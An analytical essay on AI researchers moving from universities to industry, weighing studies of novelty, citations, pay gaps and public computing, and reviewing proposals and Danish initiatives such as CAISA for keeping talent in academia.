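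Liang and colleagues also compared AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020. Company teams' papers from 2015 were 74% more likely than academic teams' papers to be among the most cited 10% five years later. In 2020, the median novelty score of academic teams was 2.8 times that of company teams. They conclude that the two kinds of research complement each other and that AI needs both.

This is a good reason not to treat industry's research as a loss to science, but it is less reassuring about researchers leaving universities. When academics worked with company researchers, their papers gained citations but were less novel than the work of purely academic teams. The benefits of having both kinds of research therefore depend on enough academics continuing to work separately from companies. Jurowetzki and his co-authors also reported in 2025 that researchers' work became less novel after they moved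 to industry, which suggests that researchers cannot simply take academic habits into a company.

Liang and colleagues found that company papers were 42% more disruptive on average than academic ones. But according to Wu and colleagues, the 2025 article found that researchers' work became less disruptive the longer they spent in industry. Both findings could be true if companies hire people whose work is already unusually disruptive.

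*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) takes a more favourable view of Jurowetzki's own results, treating the initial rise in citations after a move as a sign that companies have real advantages in doing influential research. The timing of hires may explain part of the rise, but better data and more computing power very likely contribute too.

In 2021, Jurowetzki and colleagues stressed the limits of large models and worried about the field's reliance on more data and computing power. These models have since improved greatly in language, programming and mathematics, largely through that approach. If governments had persuaded many researchers to abandon it in 2021, they might have delayed much of this progress. Very capable models can still use a lot of energy, reproduce biases in their data and leave control with a few firms, but their success makes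 it harder to argue that the field had settled on an inferior technique.

Jurowetzki and his co-authors concede that it is hard to establish what the same scientists would have done had they stayed at universities. They might have explored leaner methods, or worked on deep learning with too little computing power to make much progress. Universities took up deep learning too, so many of those who left would probably have worked on it anyway.

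As a more manageable test, Klinger and his co-authors suggest following individual researchers to see whether their topics change when they join a company or start collaborating with one. The 2025 article partly does this with its novelty scores, but the scores do not show which subjects a researcher has taken up or abandoned.

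## What the authors propose for universities and governments

In 2021, Jurowetzki and colleagues recommended making public research organisations more attractive to talented AI researchers through equipment, research funding and coordinated frameworks. They also wanted these organisations to promote their results the way companies do.

Jurowetzki and his co-authors doubted that public funding at its 2021 level could compete with private laboratories, and spending figures support this doubt. Google spent roughly $1.5 billion in 2019 on DeepMind, its British AI laboratory, according to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*. US federal agencies spent or planned to spend about the same amount on AI in 2021.

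### A division of labour

The authors advised public institutes to study fairness, security and accessibility, and to explore techniques that need less data and computing power. They advised against copying industry's software frameworks (the toolkits researchers use to build models) or its cloud infrastructure. Public researchers could then do useful work without outspending industry, and would counter the narrowing of research that the authors feared.

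Much of this division already exists for large models. *Open science falling behind in the era of artificial intelligence* cites the AI Index Report 2025, which counted 55 notable AI models from industry and none from academia.

Brookings doubts that AI research can be divided this way. Google's researchers developed the transformer as basic research, and companies built it into products almost immediately. When basic and applied work overlap this much, a university that stops working on the most advanced systems may also fall behind in the underlying science. Brookings therefore wants academics to keep taking part in cutting-edge research.

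This argument is mainly against leaving basic research to universities and commercialisation to companies. Jurowetzki and his co-authors divide the work by subject, so the argument applies only partly to their proposal. But their proposal has a related weakness, because anyone who wants to study the security or fairness of the most capable systems needs access to them, and companies decide who gets it. Brookings also recommends giving academics and other independent experts the means to audit the most important industry systems. Without something like that, public researchers would often have to study smaller models and hope that the results also apply to the most capable ones.

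The division of labour would also do little to keep the people most likely to leave. A researcher who wants to train very large models has no reason to stay at an institute that has decided not to train them. The proposal is better suited to protecting the variety of research, which it could do even if many star researchers left. In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), Jurowetzki and his co-authors asked whether academia can keep "enough talent" to shape AI and counterbalance corporate laboratories, a more modest and realistic goal than keeping everyone.

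### Would better equipment keep researchers?

University researchers lack computing power. In Canada, academic demand for graphics chips grew 25-fold in about a decade, and the national research computing platform could meet only 20% of it, according to Brookings. In 2021, industry's models on a well-known image-recognition benchmark were on average 29 times larger than academic ones.

The 2021 study allows a rough estimate of how many departures more computing power could prevent. It found that deep-learning researchers were between 19% and 76% more likely to leave than other AI researchers, depending on what the model held constant. If a shortage of computing power explained this whole difference and governments ended the shortage, departures among deep-learning researchers would fall by between 16% (1 − 1/1.19) and 43% (1 − 1/1.76).

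Even at the top of that range, most of the departures would still happen. The actual effect could be smaller, since companies also offer deep-learning researchers large private datasets, which a public computer would not provide. It could be larger if researchers in other parts of AI also leave because they lack computing power. The 2021 finding that researchers who collaborate with companies are less likely to join them gives this kind of policy some support, if they stay because collaboration gives them access to computers.

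Providing equipment does less to counter the pull of industry. If companies recruit the people with the most impressive results, helping university researchers get better results also makes them more attractive to recruiters. The authors' proposal to promote public research has the same drawback. Miserocchi and colleagues found that researchers become more likely to join a top firm after a leading AI conference accepts their work. A university press office that publicises a young researcher's work may likewise help companies find people to recruit.

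Recognition can also help universities recruit. In the same study, female students and postdocs became more likely to get tenure-track posts after a publication, while the movement to top firms was stronger among men. Publicity would therefore probably bring researchers more offers from both universities and firms, and their choice would depend on the terms of those offers.

### Competing on pay

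Akcigit and colleagues estimate that companies pay researchers in the top 1% $1.5 million a year more than universities do, about five times the gap in 2001. Closing this gap for 100 researchers would cost $150 million a year, and companies could respond by raising their offers.

Universities could more easily match industry pay for ordinary researchers, whose earnings rise by 63% when they move to a company instead of another university. But universities cannot easily tell who is about to leave. Akcigit and his co-authors found a departure rate of 3.4% a year. At that rate, about 28 of every 29 researchers who received a general pay rise would have stayed that year anyway.

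Brookings suggests a more selective approach, modelled on the Canada Research Chairs, which give chosen academics competitive salaries and research grants. Such a scheme spends less on academics who would have stayed anyway, but it requires universities to invest in the same leading researchers that companies want, and it widens the pay differences between academics.

Sanders and Schneier share the 2025 article's concern about a brain drain but object to universities joining a pay race. They argue that universities should raise pay for doctoral students and postdocs and limit pay growth for prominent professors. They also want promotion committees to reward academics who advise governments, engage the public, maintain open-source software or help non-profit groups.

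They argue, in part, that important science is the work of teams. They cite a study of publications from 1900 to 2011 which found that papers by larger collaborations had more impact, even excluding self-citations. This is a fair objection to paying one person as much as a whole department, but it does not show that teams can easily replace their leading members. Gofman and Jin found that students founded fewer AI companies after tenured professors left, which suggests that universities often can't replace them.

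The evidence on who leaves supports raising junior pay more than it supports capping senior pay. Both of Jurowetzki's studies found that younger researchers are more likely to move to industry, and a few thousand dollars matter more to a postdoc than to a well-paid professor. A cap would save money for those raises, but it would also give the most sought-after professors another reason to leave.

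Sanders and Schneier hope that intellectual freedom will make up for lower university pay. Researchers accept a 20% pay cut for industry jobs that let them publish, which gives a rough idea of how much of the gap this freedom could offset. If an academic can earn 63% more at a company that forbids publishing, and values the freedom to publish at 20% of that salary, the company's offer is still worth about 30% more than the university's (1.63 × 0.8 = 1.30). Freedom to publish therefore makes up for about half of the average pay gap, and much less at the top. Some academics will value it more than that. Universities may also gain an advantage as companies become more secretive, because a company that bans publication can no longer offer both higher pay and the freedom to publish.

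### Replacing those who leave and welcoming them back

Universities could also accept that many researchers will leave, and focus on replacing them. Brookings recommends that the United States admit more immigrants with AI expertise, so that organisations that cannot outbid the largest companies can still hire good people. This fits Gofman's finding that departures had no measurable effect on students' AI start-ups when the university hired a replacement with similar credentials. But Akcigit and colleagues find that industry increasingly attracts foreign-born researchers, so companies would probably hire many of the newcomers too.

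Some researchers who left might come back if universities made it easier. SwissCore's *The AI Talent Equation* lists the difficulty of returning from the private sector and the heavy dependence of academic careers on publication metrics among the reasons European academia struggles to keep AI talent. Researchers publish far less after moving to industry, so a hiring committee that counts papers will rank them below colleagues who never left, whatever they learned at the company. Changing how committees judge such candidates would cost far less than matching industry pay. It would also bring back some of the unwritten knowledge that the authors fear universities are losing.

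### The scale of public computing

The main American proposal for public computing power is the National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers and students access to computers, datasets and other tools. Brookings describes a commitment of $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, but this figure comes from a task force's proposal of January 2023. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together expected to spend $650 billion on AI in 2026, which is about $430 million every six hours.

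The comparison makes the public effort look smaller than it is, because much of the companies' money goes on data centres that serve customers, which universities do not need for research. Even so, a programme of this size could support many medium-sized projects but could not match the largest companies in training new models, which is consistent with the authors' doubts in 2021.

The European Union's plans are larger. In February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced an initiative to raise €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", computing centres with more than 100,000 advanced chips each. An informal call in summer 2025 drew 76 proposals, covering 16 member states, for the five centres then planned, according to *En dansk gigafabrik til kunstig intelligens?* (Bro and Søgaard, 2026), a Danish policy brief on whether Denmark should host one. The €20 billion, about $23 billion,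 is roughly 3.5% of what the four American companies expected to spend in 2026 alone.

It is also uncertain how much of this capacity university researchers will get. Bro and Søgaard point out that the EU has said little about how the centres will operate or whether they must support research. The choice of chips also affects who uses the centres. Chips designed for training models mainly attract researchers and large companies, while small firms and public institutions usually get more from chips designed for inference (running a finished model).

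Bro and Søgaard think there is more demand now for inference than for training, and they suggest that a centre built for inference might benefit more of Danish society. They may be right, but such a centre would do less for a scientist thinking of leaving a university because it lacks the machines to train large models. Governments that want gigafactories to slow the brain drain would have to reserve training capacity for academics, and probably offer it below the market price.

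The costs also recur. Chips account for an estimated two-thirds of a data centre's costs, and operators typically replace them every two or three years, so equipment bought with a single grant would need replacing long before a young researcher's career is over. Bro and Søgaard add that a publicly run gigafactory would have to pay enough to attract the necessary expertise. Providing public computing power therefore still means competing with industry pay to hire and keep the people who run the machines.

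### Jurowetzki's projects in Denmark

Jurowetzki's own work follows the 2021 advice fairly closely. AI Denmark, which the Danish Industry Foundation supports, shares knowledge with companies without requiring researchers to leave the university. Aalborg University also lists him on the steering committee of its research computing unit. He contributes to open-source development of large language models in Denmark, according to his ing.dk speaker biography, *Roman Jurowetzki*.

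Sanders and Schneier recommend Apertus, a publicly developed Swiss language model, as an example for other countries. Two technical universities built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released its data, development process, code and weights. It follows data-licensing rules and covers local European languages, and its makers are not trying to match the most capable commercial systems. This is close to the division of labour that Jurowetzki and his co-authors proposed, though building the model still required a national supercomputing centre.

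Since 2025, Jurowetzki has also been one of ten lead researchers at CAISA, Denmark's national centre for AI in society, which the universities of Copenhagen and Aalborg lead. The centre studies both AI technology and its effects on people and society, and it advises public authorities and companies. It could help governments avoid the shortage of independent experts that the authors worry about.

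CAISA's budget is small. Witten and Hennings (2025), in *AAU part of new AI-center*, report that it will receive 50 million Danish kroner (about $7.5 million) over its first three years. Meta reportedly offered a single researcher about eight times that amount per year. In November 2025 the centre received another 45 million kroner for work with Statistics Denmark on research and infrastructure, according to the University of Copenhagen's *CAISA receives large-scale funding for collaboration on infrastructure and research* (2025). Statistics Denmark holds detailed records on the country's whole population. If the collaboration gives AI researchers secure access to these records, the researchers will have a reason to stay in public research that a technology company would find hard to match.

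Jurowetzki has also continued to argue against copying industry's infrastructure. The programme for a talk he gave with two CAISA colleagues, ing.dk's *Beyond Monoliths* (2025), presents open-source tools and interchangeable parts as an alternative to both global technology companies and costly national systems. According to Bro and Søgaard, the three have proposed a national "orchestration layer". In computing, this usually means software that directs each user's task to one of several underlying systems, which makes it easier to change suppliers. Its aim is national control over AI services, and keeping researchers in universities is at most a side benefit. Denmark would still depend on foreign hardware, since no European company can yet supply the chips for a gigafactory.
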